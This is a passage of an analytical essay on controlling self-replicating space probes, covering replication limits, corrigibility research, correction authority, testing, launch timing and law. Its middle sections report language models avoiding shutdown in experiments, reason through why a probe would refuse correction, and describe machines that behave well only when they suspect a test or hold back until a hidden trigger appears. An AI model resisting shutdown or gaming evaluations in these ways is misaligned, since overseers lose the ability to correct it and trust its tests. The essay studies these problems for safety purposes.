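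The planned fleet involves about 2.1 million copyings. To keep the chance of any inherited failure below 1 per cent, the counter must fail less often than once in 210 million copyings. With a second, independent counter, each can fail about once in 88,000 copyings. The second counter helps less than you might expect, because a line that has lost one counter keeps reproducing with only the other to stop it.

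### Ellery's shrinking tail

Ellery bases his limit on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides. His machine stores its description in magnetic core memory, an array of tiny magnetic rings that hold one bit each. A tail of blank rings leads into the array. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one ring from its tail, and it gives the child a tail of the same shortened length. A machine with no tail left cannot reproduce. Ellery prefers removing a ring to changing a number in software because removal is more robust. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he says the designers choose the tail's length according to how many generations they need.

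Since the parent loses a ring too, the tail limits the size of the whole family. If each machine makes one child per round, the population doubles every round, and a tail of 20 rings allows at most 2²⁰ machines, or about a million. Ellery prefers two children per round, which triples the population each round and reaches his lunar target of 1.5 million in 13 rounds instead of 20 or 21. But both children need tails of the same length, so the machine needs a second counter to register when it has made two. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep making children without removing any more rings. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells often reactivate an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres.

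He expects the version with one child per round to be reliable. It would add about eight rounds, which is 4,000 years for a probe that takes 500 years to copy itself but only a few decades for the fast copiers he has in mind. That seems a minor delay in exchange for removing the part most likely to cause a runaway.

Ellery instead adds a last line of defence, a computer virus stored in every machine. If a machine starts on a third child, the virus rewrites the neural networks that control it. It turns each network into a *quine*, a program that outputs a copy of itself, because a network devoted to that does other work badly. Setting every connection to zero would be simplest, but metal whiskers sometimes grow in electronics and could rejoin the severed circuits. The trigger has to count children separately, because a trigger that relied on the stuck counter would never activate.

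### Withholding parts or instructions

A limited stock of essential parts is harder to defeat than a counter. Freitas and Merkle call a design a "vitamin architecture" if the replicator depends on components it cannot make. Ellery and Eiben plan two such restrictions for the Moon. Earth would supply salt, which the factory needs for magnets, glass and silicone, and a depot near the lunar south pole would supply scarce metals such as tungsten and cobalt. Stopping either delivery would stop replication. They note that the depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars.

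No depot can serve a fleet spread over many stars, so the first probe would have to carry the whole stock of chips and divide it among its descendants. At 10 kilograms of chips per probe, a fleet of 2,047 needs about 20 tonnes. This limit on fleet size fails only if a probe learns to make chips or somebody else supplies them. The NASA study predicted the second problem on Earth, where a black market might sell "bootstrap kits" that let machines sterilised by their makers reproduce again.

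In a *broadcast architecture*, the machines carry no blueprint and build only from instructions sent by a transmitter. Freitas and Merkle compare them to ribosomes, which make proteins from instructions sent out by the cell nucleus. Blocking the messages stops production. A transmitter at home could in principle control machines at a distant star this way, because sending a billion-bit description over 500 years takes only one bit every 16 seconds. Adding the terabyte network from the earlier example would raise the required rate to about 500 bits per second.

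However, fixed instructions can't allow for unfamiliar rock. If the broadcast is more general, the probe must work out the details itself, which brings it closer to having its own plan. It could also record the broadcast. Even a machine that never received a plan might make one. The NASA study cites designs by Laing for machines that reproduce by inspecting their own bodies. Broadcasting therefore suits simple machines better than ones clever enough to work alone at another star.

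Freitas and Merkle helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety principles for molecular nanotechnology. One principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but self-replicating probes are designed to do so. A probe would come closest to complying if it depended on outside supplies of parts it could not make ("vitamins") or on broadcast instructions.

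### Letting only some probes reproduce

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) proposes keeping the whole fleet under orders. The first probes would travel to the 10 to 100 nearest stars at one hundredth of light speed. Each would set up an uninhabited factory, which Barlow calls a colony, to send out more probes. Later hops could be as long as 100 light years, so about 1,000 generations would cover the Galaxy.

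Colonies would be either "branch nodes", which send out new probes, or "end nodes", which only explore. Once probes had studied the first million or so systems, each branch node would send about ten full probes to found new branches. It would explore the other stars nearby with reduced probes that lack the equipment to build a factory. A reduced probe reports what it finds and eventually runs out of fuel. Because it cannot copy itself, it would not pass on any faults. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications from roughly 400 billion to 400 million.

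Each colony would report to the one that founded it and take revised instructions from it, so orders would ultimately come from Earth. A probe that found complex life would report and wait. Every 100 years, the first colonies would ask Earth, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would tell all the other colonies to stop building probes.

This stops the mission if the makers die out or lose interest, but the order may not reach later generations of colonies. To reach a colony of the thousandth generation through its ancestors, it must pass through 999 others. If each relays it correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it arrives only 37 per cent of the time. It would arrive much more often if neighbouring colonies also passed it on. A safer version would give every colony its own permit to build, so that a broken relay would stop construction instead of letting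 it continue.

### Switching machines off and sending predators

The NASA team also proposed using a remote signal to cut a factory's main power supply. It thought this would be easier than stopping a living thing, because a machine generates its power in one place, while each cell of a living thing makes its own. The team was less confident about controlling large numbers of machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes. It suggested that these might become infertile when crowded, or that people might build predators to take them apart.

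The team claimed that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if destruction was much faster than replication. The number of predators needed also depends on how soon they start. Suppose that 1,000 unwanted machines double in number every 500 years, and that each predator takes one apart every ten years. The machines increase by about 1.4 a year at first, so 14 predators would hold them steady and a few more would eventually eliminate them. If no predators were sent for 5,000 years, there would be about a million machines, and it would take about 14,000 predators to stop the increase.

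Predators would spend most of their time travelling between stars, so they would probably have to reproduce to be numerous enough to be useful. The makers would then have a second self-replicating fleet to control. Even then, the predators might not destroy all the prey, since many prey survive in Forgan's model. Wiley observes that predators barely slow the prey's growth unless they destroy probes almost as fast as new ones appear.

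### Why a probe might refuse a correction

The NASA team asked whether a self-replicating machine could have an off switch that outsiders can always use and the machine can never get around, but it reached no firm conclusion. It doubted that read-only commands would be enough, because clever software can bypass them and a machine that repairs itself can probably rewire itself.

A probe can have a reason to resist correction even if it doesn't fear death. Suppose its goal is to survey as many stars as possible, and it expects its descendants to survey 1,000. A message from home would change the goal so that they avoid any star with planets, leaving 200 stars. The probe compares the two futures using its current goal, so refusing scores 1,000 and accepting scores 200. Understanding that its makers had made a mistake would give it a reason to accept the correction only if its goal includes doing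 what they want.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that people often conclude too much from this kind of reasoning. A machine may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, that could outweigh its interest in continuing. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing might be disastrous, which gives a machine that aims to avoid disasters another reason to comply.

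He also doubts that experiments on present-day AI show much. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. But when a team at Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to comply, they no longer resisted.

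Thorstad is right that machines won't inevitably resist correction. But makers most need to correct a probe when they have specified its goal badly, and their mistakes may include failing to make it respect their wishes. Clear instructions are also harder to guarantee when the sender and the machine have not shared a language for thousands of years.

### Attempts to build a machine that accepts correction

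In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a corrigible machine should do. By Thorstad's account, it should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and never manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair its own safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the requirements for a machine with a shutdown button:

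1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to cause the press.
4. Any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

One early approach was *utility indifference*, which adds to the machine's score whatever it would lose by being corrected. In the survey example, accepting the correction would add 800, so both futures would score 1,000 and the probe would have no reason to refuse. But it would also have no reason to keep its receiver working, and it would leave the receiver out of its copies if that saved metal for more surveys. Nayebi notes that such methods don't ensure that successors inherit the obedience, which is what a self-replicating fleet needs most.

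Nayebi proves that no single reward, added up over time and maximised, can meet all five requirements in every environment where the machine can shut itself down, it can tamper with its own reward, and some disasters earn it a little reward. He therefore uses five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He weights them far enough apart that doing the task well can never make up for breaking a safety rule.

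This design meets the requirements in principle, but it would be very slow at another star. To score well on deference, the machine has to wait for a person's approval before it acts, and at five light years each approval takes ten years. The makers could put a stored judge on board to give approvals, but then they would need a way to correct the judge.

The guarantee also gets weaker over time. Nayebi allows for small errors in learning the scores and in planning, and he requires every new machine to inherit all five scores. His upper limit on the chance of a failure includes the factor

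(γ^(−*T*) − 1)/(γ^(−1) − 1),

where *T* is the number of rounds of decisions and γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward keeps its value from one round to the next. With γ at 0.99, the factor is 1 for a single round and about 2.3 million for 1,000 rounds. The real risk may be much lower, but for a long mission the proof would promise very little unless the errors were extremely small. If someone alters a machine after launch, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi shows that a check over a limited number of steps is feasible, so a probe could test a new copy's early behaviour but not certify it for ever.

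Other recent work starts from different assumptions. In the *off-switch game*, a machine tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as useful information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this only works if the machine already aims to satisfy the person, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assumption that the machine serves human preferences. It requires preferences about what the machine does to be independent of preferences about whether it is switched off. ("Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, much as in Nayebi's ranking.)

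Some of these methods work partly by making the machine less useful. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in simple grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents therefore don't resist shutdown, but they choose the length of a run more or less at random, even when a longer one would let them achieve far more. A probe built this way might not protect itself on a fifty-year flight.

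### Who may send a correction

Even a perfectly corrigible probe needs a way to identify whose orders to follow. Barlow has the orders come from Earth but does not say who would give them. After 10,000 years, the organisation that launched the probes will probably no longer exist, and several governments may claim to be its successor.

A digital signature lets the probe check that the sender has the right key, but not whether the sender deserves to have it. If the key is handed over once a century, with a 1 per cent chance each time that it goes to someone who will misuse it, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 handovers is 63 per cent.

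The makers could reduce the risk of losing control by splitting the authority among nine keys and having the probe accept any message signed with five. If each key has a 20 per cent chance of being lost and a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that too few survive is about 2 per cent, and the chance that a thief gets enough is about 0.09 per cent. These figures assume that keys are lost or stolen independently, but a conqueror who took over the whole planet might get all nine. Better mathematics or computers could also let someone forge the signatures. The keyholders can send the probes a new signature scheme, but only before the old one can be forged.

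The makers might require fewer keys to stop the probes than to redirect them. In a survey mission, a false order to stop would mean losing some data, while a false order to build weapons could give the sender a fleet of factories. If rival heirs sent conflicting orders, the probes could pause until enough of the keyholders agreed. Making the probes easy to stop is less suitable for an archive, where a false order to stop maintenance could destroy what the makers wanted to preserve.

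### Closed, open and expiring channels

If the correction channel is closed at launch, nobody can use it to take control of the probes or to fix a bad first specification. An open channel allows both for as long as the probes last. A third option is to accept corrections for a few centuries, while the makers or people they trained can still send them, and then close the channel permanently.

An invented example shows how these compare. Suppose the makers would eventually correct 80 per cent of bad specifications through an open channel, but somebody has a 30 per cent chance of capturing it over 10,000 years. A channel that closes after 500 years allows them to correct only 60 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance of capture. If every capture is a disaster, the chances of a bad outcome are:

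| Chance that the first specification is bad | Closed channel | Open channel | Channel that closes after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 38% | 26% |

The closed channel does best only when the makers are almost certain that they got the goal right. The early closing date works well here because most faults show up within 500 years. If only 10 per cent of bad specifications were found and corrected in that time, the expiring channel's figure in the last row would rise to 55 per cent, and the open channel would be better. Problems such as slow drift and unfamiliar forms of life might take longer to appear.

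Barlow's colonies work differently: they query Earth every 100 years, and the probes' permission to continue expires unless Earth renews it. The fleet therefore stops expanding even if its makers have died out. Someone who stole the key could still renew the permission, and a mutant probe that no longer checked for it could outnumber the others. A survey loses little by stopping when nobody is left to read its reports, but a backup of civilisation would have to continue without a reply, since Earth's silence may mean that the backup is needed.

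## Testing the design and deciding whether to launch

There may be nobody at another star to replace a stuck counter, so the makers would want to find as many faults as they could before launch, while repairs are still easy. They could run the probe's software through simulated missions, examine how it reasons, and test the hardware close to home. They would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

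### Simulated missions

Finnveden and colleagues would test an AI system mainly by simulating important situations and watching what it does. They would test high-stakes situations more than routine ones. For example, the system might play a pivotal role in a crisis or see something suspicious that it ought to report. For a survey probe, testers could simulate a planet with doubtful signs of life, a neighbouring probe that has begun building too many copies of itself, or an order from home to stop.

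A machine that wanted to pass its tests could behave well whenever it suspected one. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the machine would notice any flaw that gave a test away, and could then design tests that left the machine unsure whether it was being tested. To build a machine cleverer than the testers, Finnveden and colleagues would increase capability in small steps and have several testers, with extra computing power, check each slightly stronger machine.

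Testing becomes less reliable the more often the machine recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises about 20 per cent of tests, testing still works, because a machine that misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test would do so in most runs. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, a thousand tests would catch such a machine about once. The true rate could also be higher than the measured one, because a model may suspect a test without revealing it.

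Testers can't produce every situation. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the prime factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. A machine could behave well until somebody showed it those factors, and no test would reveal its plan. A simpler signal might be the result of a chemical experiment that is too complicated to simulate accurately. If the result looked right, a probe could conclude that its surroundings were real.

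Long histories are also hard to simulate. In the earlier example, a line of probes stopped checking for life after 500 generations without finding any. In the slow fleet, that takes 500,000 years. A simulation running a thousand times faster than real time would need 500 years to reproduce it. One running a million times faster would need six months, but its planets would probably be much cruder. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody could test, which for a probe might mean supervising it at every new star.

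### Inspecting the machine's reasoning

Testers can also study the machine's computation, if they have tools for interpreting it. Finnveden and colleagues would treat it as a warning sign if a machine was trying to work out whether it was in a test. Better tools might let testers change the machine's beliefs so that it thought nobody was testing it. Testers might even give it the belief that its ancestors had found no life for 500 generations, without simulating that history.

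This would take a lot of work. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, as a made-up but plausible figure, that a human-level AI might need 50 days to understand 50,000 of a network's adjustable numbers. They base this on an OpenAI team's detailed study of a small part of a neural network. At that rate, the 500-billion-number network from the earlier example would take about 1.4 million years. A million copies of the AI could finish in 500 days, which seems feasible for people who can build starships. However, the copies might understand every part and still miss what the parts do together.

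Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop highly transparent AGI, but they acknowledge that AI systems may become harder to analyse as they grow more complex. An inspection before launch covers only the network as it is at that time, and the probes' networks will change as they learn.

If the probes carry a human emulation as a stored judge, testers could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies of it. Some copies might be under stress or drugged, and others might have spent years in unusual surroundings. Finnveden and colleagues think this would give an excellent understanding of the person's goals, but the testing could also be cruel to the copies.

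### How much a clean record proves

If every trial has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So *n* trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A probe that has correctly left a million simulated living worlds alone could still have a failure rate of three in a million. If the Milky Way has 250 million living worlds, as in the earlier example, the fleet might disturb 750 of them. To be confident that the expected number was below one, the makers would need 750 million trials without a failure, or three for every real living world.

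Even that assumes that the simulated worlds resemble the real ones. If 1 per cent of living worlds are of a kind that nobody thought to simulate, the trials don't show how the probe would behave at those 2.5 million worlds. A probe with a perfect record in the trials could still fail at half of them and disturb 1.25 million living worlds. The makers would probably learn more by asking people with very different ideas about life to invent test cases than by running another million of their own.

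Simple parts are easier to test in large numbers than whole probes. The generation counter in the previous section had to fail less than once in 210 million copyings, and showing that it does takes about 630 million trials without a failure. No one could build that many probes for a test, but a bench rig that worked the counter a thousand times a second would finish in just over a week. The test wouldn't show how the counter behaves after centuries of radiation, or whether the factory can build another as good. Even so, being able to run so many trials is a reason to make safeguards out of small, separate parts that engineers can test to destruction.

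### Trial fleets

A probe with no factory would be a fairly safe way to test the engine, receiver, life detector and decision-making software, because if it went wrong, the makers would have only one bad machine. At a tenth of light speed, it would reach the nearest star in 42 years, and its report would take another 4.2 years to arrive. But it couldn't test copying, and its software might behave differently once it controlled a factory.

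The makers could test copying on an asteroid in the solar system, using chips from Earth so that the trial would end when the chips ran out. If each copy took five years to make, ten generations would take 50 years. The trial would show whether the factory could make its other parts from rock. It would also reveal serious decay. For example, if each copy lost 1 per cent of its parent's ability, the tenth generation would be about 10 per cent worse than the original.

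Engineers would not notice slower faults. In Kowald's model of decaying probes, a fleet can cross the Galaxy only if it loses less than about one part in 9,000 per generation. Over ten generations that adds up to about 0.1 per cent, which engineers might not be able to tell from ordinary variation. Selection would be even harder to detect. If a variant with a 10 per cent advantage began as one probe in a million, it would still make up only 2.6 in a million after ten generations, so a trial fleet of 59,000 probably wouldn't contain one.

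The makers could expand in stages, using each stage as the test for the next, but the stages would have to be small. After *N* copyings without a failure, a further *M* copyings might bring up to 3*M*/*N* failures. To keep this number below one, each stage must add less than a third of the copyings already done. Going from 1,000 copyings to the 2.1 million of the earlier 20-generation fleet would take about 27 stages, with a pause after each one for reports to reach home. Few makers would be that patient, and even after the last stage they would know little about the thousandth generation.

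### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

Testing can't remove all the risk, so some people have asked whether anyone sensible would build these machines. The best-known dispute began in 1980, when Frank Tipler, extending an argument by Michael Hart, claimed that alien civilisations would have sent self-replicating probes. Estimates from that period suggested such probes could fill the Galaxy in 4 to 300 million years. Since none are here, Tipler concluded that the civilisations don't exist.

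Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that wise civilisations would never build such probes, an argument Michaud cites. According to Wiley, they feared that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers or turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Tipler's original paper had already offered stillborn copies as an answer.

Sagan and Newman's argument explains why we see no probes only if every capable civilisation is prudent and restrains all its members for as long as it lasts. Wiley's lowest estimate of the number of societies that have ever arisen in the Galaxy, counting colonies, is 100,000. If each had about a one in 144,000 chance of ever launching probes, there would be an even chance that none of them did. Ellery objects to all such explanations because they have to apply to everybody. He also thinks the technology is too useful for fear to keep everyone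 from developing it.

Tipler needs only one civilisation to launch. But he also assumes that engineers can foresee the dangerous mutations and that their restrictions will last.

Wiley thinks the two sides were imagining different machines. The danger Sagan and Newman describe makes sense for a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds self-replication to a probe much like today's. Tipler's confidence makes sense for a far older civilisation whose highly intelligent probes would notice if one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal. Wiley's proposed test is whether we can imagine the disaster happening to a group of wise humans exploring the Galaxy. If we can't, we shouldn't expect it from such intelligent probes.

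I don't think this test is as reassuring as it sounds.

Wise humans can have descendants who want different things, and in Hanson's model of a spreading frontier, lineages come to neglect everything except speed even though none of them malfunctions. A clever probe that rejects damaged copies would also pass on a badly chosen goal accurately. Whoever makes the first launch is a beginner, much closer to Sagan and Newman's picture than to Tipler's. Sagan and Newman's argument is weak as a claim about all aliens, since a single exception would disprove it, but better as advice to people considering a first launch.

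### What a delay costs

Waiting gives the makers time to improve the goal, but by Ord's figures, about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies they could still reach become unreachable each year.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. On a utilitarian view that counts all possible future lives, he calculated that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Even a short delay would still lose an enormous number of potential lives. Bostrom estimated the loss at more than ten trillion per second for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our own, even if its inhabitants were all biological humans, with ten billion around each star.

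The same reasoning applies to choosing a goal. If more work raised the chance of a good goal from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected value of the launch would rise by a fiftieth. At the current rate of loss given by Ord, a launch would have to be delayed by roughly 100 million years to lose that much. Delaying a mission within the Milky Way loses no galaxies, only the starlight that goes unused in the meantime.

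The calculation changes if the makers might die out before they launch. Let *p* be the chance of a good goal after waiting *T* years, *r* the share of galaxies lost each year and *x* the yearly risk of extinction. If a good launch scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)^*T*(1 − *x*)^*T*.

The table uses invented figures for *p*: 50 per cent now, 60 per cent after a century, 70 per cent after 1,000 years and 75 per cent after 10,000.

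| Yearly risk of extinction | Launch now | Wait 100 years | Wait 1,000 years | Wait 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 59% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 54% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 50% | 22% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

Finnveden and colleagues, citing Ord's *The Precipice*, put the risk from natural disasters alone at about one in 10,000 this century, which roughly matches the top row. With only that risk, the makers should wait 10,000 years. The best of the delays in the table is 1,000 years if the risk is 0.01 per cent a year and a century if it is 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, they should launch at once. The lost galaxies don't change any figure in the table. Even at 0.01 per cent a year, the expected loss from extinction is about 600,000 times the loss from the galaxies.

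The case for launching early in a dangerous century assumes that a bad launch is no worse than no launch. If a bad launch scores −1 instead of 0, launching now is worth 0 on average, because the good and bad outcomes cancel. Waiting a century at a 1 per cent yearly risk is worth about 0.07, so waiting is better even in the bottom row. The makers could also spend the century reducing the risk of extinction, which Bostrom thinks should be the main priority.

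The risk of human extinction is a reason to hurry the launch only if the probes' mission would still achieve something after we were gone. An archive might still be useful, but no one would be left to read the results of a survey.

Bostrom adds that people who care mainly about those already alive should weigh speed against safety, since nobody living now will benefit if the delay is long. They might accept a riskier launch than someone who counts every future life equally.

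### Racing and overtaking

If the makers have rivals, waiting could let somebody else's goal spread instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that the first to settle other stars could gain a lasting advantage. They also support MacAskill's view that star systems may be easy to defend, arguing that the inhabitants could surround their system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything arriving near light speed.

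But a later launch can still arrive first. If the leader travels at a fraction *b*₁ of light speed and a faster rival leaves *D* years later at *b*₂, the rival catches up at a distance of

*b*₁*b*₂*D*/(*b*₂ − *b*₁) light years.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Head start | Rival overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 years | 10 light years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 years | 133 light years |
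| 0.99 | 0.999 | 100 years | 11,000 light years |
| 0.009 (500-year copying) | 0.091 (5-year copying) | 1,000 years | 10 light years |

The last row compares two of the self-replicating frontiers from the earlier section. A thousand years' lead gives the slow copiers about two stars, so a crude early launch secures very little if better machines are coming. Once probes travel at close to the speed of light and copy themselves quickly, a latecomer has little room to improve, and a head start matters much more. Engineers may well reach that point before anyone has settled what the probes should be for.

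A simple game shows when this leads to a race. Two rivals can each launch now, with a 50 per cent chance of a good goal, or wait and have an 80 per cent chance. If both launch at the same time, they split the stars equally, but if only one launches early, it gets 90 per cent of them. Each side's score is its share of the stars multiplied by its chance of a good goal.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
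|---|---|---|
| You wait | 40 | 8 |
| You launch early | 45 | 25 |

Each side scores more by launching early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch early and score 25, although they could have scored 40 each by waiting. If an early launch secured only 70 per cent of the stars against a rival that waited, it would score 35, so each side would prefer to wait if it trusted the other to wait too. In this example, that holds whenever the early launcher's share is below 80 per cent. The chance of being overtaken could reduce the share below that level, as could an agreement to divide the stars regardless of who arrives first.

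MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals should make such agreements while nobody knows who will win. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of an enormous prize to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share.

### Law and proposals for new rules

The main law on such a launch is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate government. A company therefore could not lawfully launch a self-replicating probe without government approval. A government probably could not keep supervising a fleet that can no longer be corrected, so such a launch arguably breaks the article.

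Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination when they explore space. If they have reason to think an activity could cause harmful interference with other countries' peaceful activities there, they must consult before going ahead. But the article doesn't define harmful contamination, and a government that has consulted can launch despite objections. The treaty doesn't mention self-replication, because it was written with the Moon and the planets in mind.

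MacAskill and Moorhouse want new rules well before anyone can settle other stars. They suggest that countries allow missions beyond the solar system only with strong international consensus, and perhaps ban settlement probes for a time. Their paper is about a period in which advanced AI speeds up technology, and they hope a pause would let people use AI advice to work out how to govern settlement. They think such a clause might get into a new space treaty without much opposition because so few people are paying attention to the subject.

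They also propose limits on taking resources within the solar system, ranging from requiring UN approval to banning it outright. These limits could take effect later, for example when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. Decisions about asteroid mining are likely to come sooner, and could set a precedent for other star systems.

Enforcing a ban would depend on the probe's speed. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of light speed takes at least as much energy as the world's electricity supply provides in about two days, which would be difficult to hide today. Accelerating Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe to one hundredth of light speed takes only what a large power station generates in half a day. Inspectors might miss that launch, but if the probe was found in time, a faster fleet could overtake it. A ban would therefore be most valuable against fast probes, which are also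 the easiest to detect while industry remains on Earth.

### Questions for a reviewer

A government or an international body reviewing a proposed launch could ask its makers:

1. Could probes that don't reproduce carry out this mission? If so, why do these need to?
2. What makes each probe stop, and how many probes will there be if one of the limits fails?
3. What will a probe do when its instructions conflict, or when none of them applies?
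4. Who chose the values, who had no say, and how would the makers find out that they had chosen badly?
5. How many times has each safeguard worked without a failure, and how many times will the fleet rely on it?
6. Which situations could the testers not simulate, and what is the probe's default in those?
7. Could the machine tell that it was in a test? What did an inspection of its reasoning find?
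8. Which single fault could affect every stored copy of the goal, or every probe?
9. Would a probe that neglected the mission leave more descendants than one that carried it out?
10. Who can stop or correct the fleet, for how long, and what will the probes do if home falls silent?
11. How might the probes harm any life they meet, and could the probes themselves suffer?
12. What would another century of work improve, and what is the risk of extinction in that time?
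13. If a rival is the reason for haste, how soon could a faster fleet overtake this one, and has anyone tried to reach an agreement?
14. Which government will authorise and supervise the launch, and which others has it consulted?
15. What finding would make the makers cancel?
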